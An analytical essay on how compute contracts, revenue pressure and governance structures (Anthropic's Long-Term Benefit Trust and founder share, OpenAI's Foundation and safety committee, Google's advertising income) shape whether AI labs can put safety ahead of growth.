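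If demand fell, researchers could at first have more compute than before, because Anthropic would have to pay for most of its chips whether or not customers used them. Taking chips away from safety experiments would save almost no money unless the company could rent them out, as xAI does to Anthropic. Pay is easier to cut, so researchers' jobs would be at greater risk than their compute.

Managers would also want to win customers back, and they could use the idle chips to train a better model. Safety research could therefore lose part of its share of compute even while the lab had spare chips. The safety budget would be cheap to protect, however. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's safety research uses roughly $1.7 billion of compute a year, about 2% of the payments due in the next 12 months.

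Large contracts for chips make a slowdown more expensive. If Anthropic held back a new model, it could still use its chips to serve customers with the old one and earn money to pay for them. But if a competitor released something better, many customers could leave at once, and Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips. A slowdown that covered every lab would remove much of that risk.

### Who can put safety first at Anthropic?

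Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may pursue goals besides profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't say how much weight each should get. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance, so the status mostly protects directors who choose to put safety first and doesn't let members of the public force them to.

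The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they can elect and remove a majority of the board, which can replace the chief executive. The Trust's special share has no expiration date. In May 2025 the Trust chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, as a director. The Trust isn't publicly known to have used its power over the board to stop a model, a contract or a budget.

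The Trust had four members and one empty seat in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the members as the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its members may be good at spotting a reckless business decision, but they would probably need help to judge whether a safety test was adequate.

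The seven founders control most other votes through a single share with 50.1% of the voting power, which lets them elect the directors the Trust doesn't choose. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. This arrangement protects the founders from investors who want faster growth, but it wouldn't help if the founders and their staff also wanted faster growth.

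Anthropic's public stockholders have little say, because their shares carry at most 49.9% of the vote, however many they buy. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Anthropic sold shares on November 18, 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, of which the company itself sold 956 million (Anthropic, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

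Investors can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money and reduce the value of employees' pay. Either effect could push managers toward growth without a shareholder vote. The early evidence is mildly reassuring, since Anthropic announced its voluntary training delay less than two weeks after its stock began trading.

### Who can put safety first at OpenAI?

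OpenAI's structure is stronger on paper. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation held about 26% of the shares then, but it can appoint and remove all the company's directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop a model's release.

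| Body | Power | Who can override it | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | Elects and removes most directors | Founders and employees together | Has chosen directors |
| Anthropic's founders | 50.1% of general votes | Nobody, while enough of them stay and agree | None known since the share offering |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes all company directors | No stockholder, though state officials can enforce its duties | Its board fired Sam Altman in 2023, before the reorganization |
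| OpenAI's safety committee | Can stop a release | The Foundation's board, which appoints it | No stopped release publicly known |

OpenAI's arrangement is less independent than the table suggests. When the company reorganized, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company board they were supposed to supervise.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the Foundation's predecessor, fired Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The case shows that a board with full legal control can still be forced to reverse a decision if employees can take the business elsewhere. Anthropic's Trust would face the same problem.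 The board never said the firing was about safety, so the case doesn't show what would happen in a dispute over a dangerous model.

OpenAI may also sell shares to the public. It confidentially filed a prospectus in June 2026 but said it hadn't decided when to go ahead, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion. No date was publicly known by early December. Unless OpenAI changes the Foundation's rights before a sale, new stockholders won't be able to choose directors either. They would still add to the pressure for growth, and a public prospectus would reveal much more about how OpenAI spends its money.

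### Google's other businesses

Google offers a partial test of whether labs rush because they depend on AI sales. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising, so Google could delay a model for months without struggling to pay its researchers. If the need for AI revenue were the main reason labs rush, Google should have been clearly more patient than OpenAI or Anthropic.

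In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and before giving the model to the UK's AI Security Institute.

Google's history gives better evidence, because its main source of revenue stayed the same while its competition changed. It demonstrated a chatbot model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but gave the public only limited access. Less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. ChatGPT prompted this change, although the technology had also improved.

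The test is only partial because Google also faces commercial pressure on AI. People who ask a rival's chatbot a question may not search Google, which threatens the advertising business that pays for the research. A lab with a secure income and no product to defend might behave differently. Google also hasn't published how much of its compute goes to safety research. The comparison therefore shows how Google releases models, but not whether advertising money supports safety research better than AI sales do.
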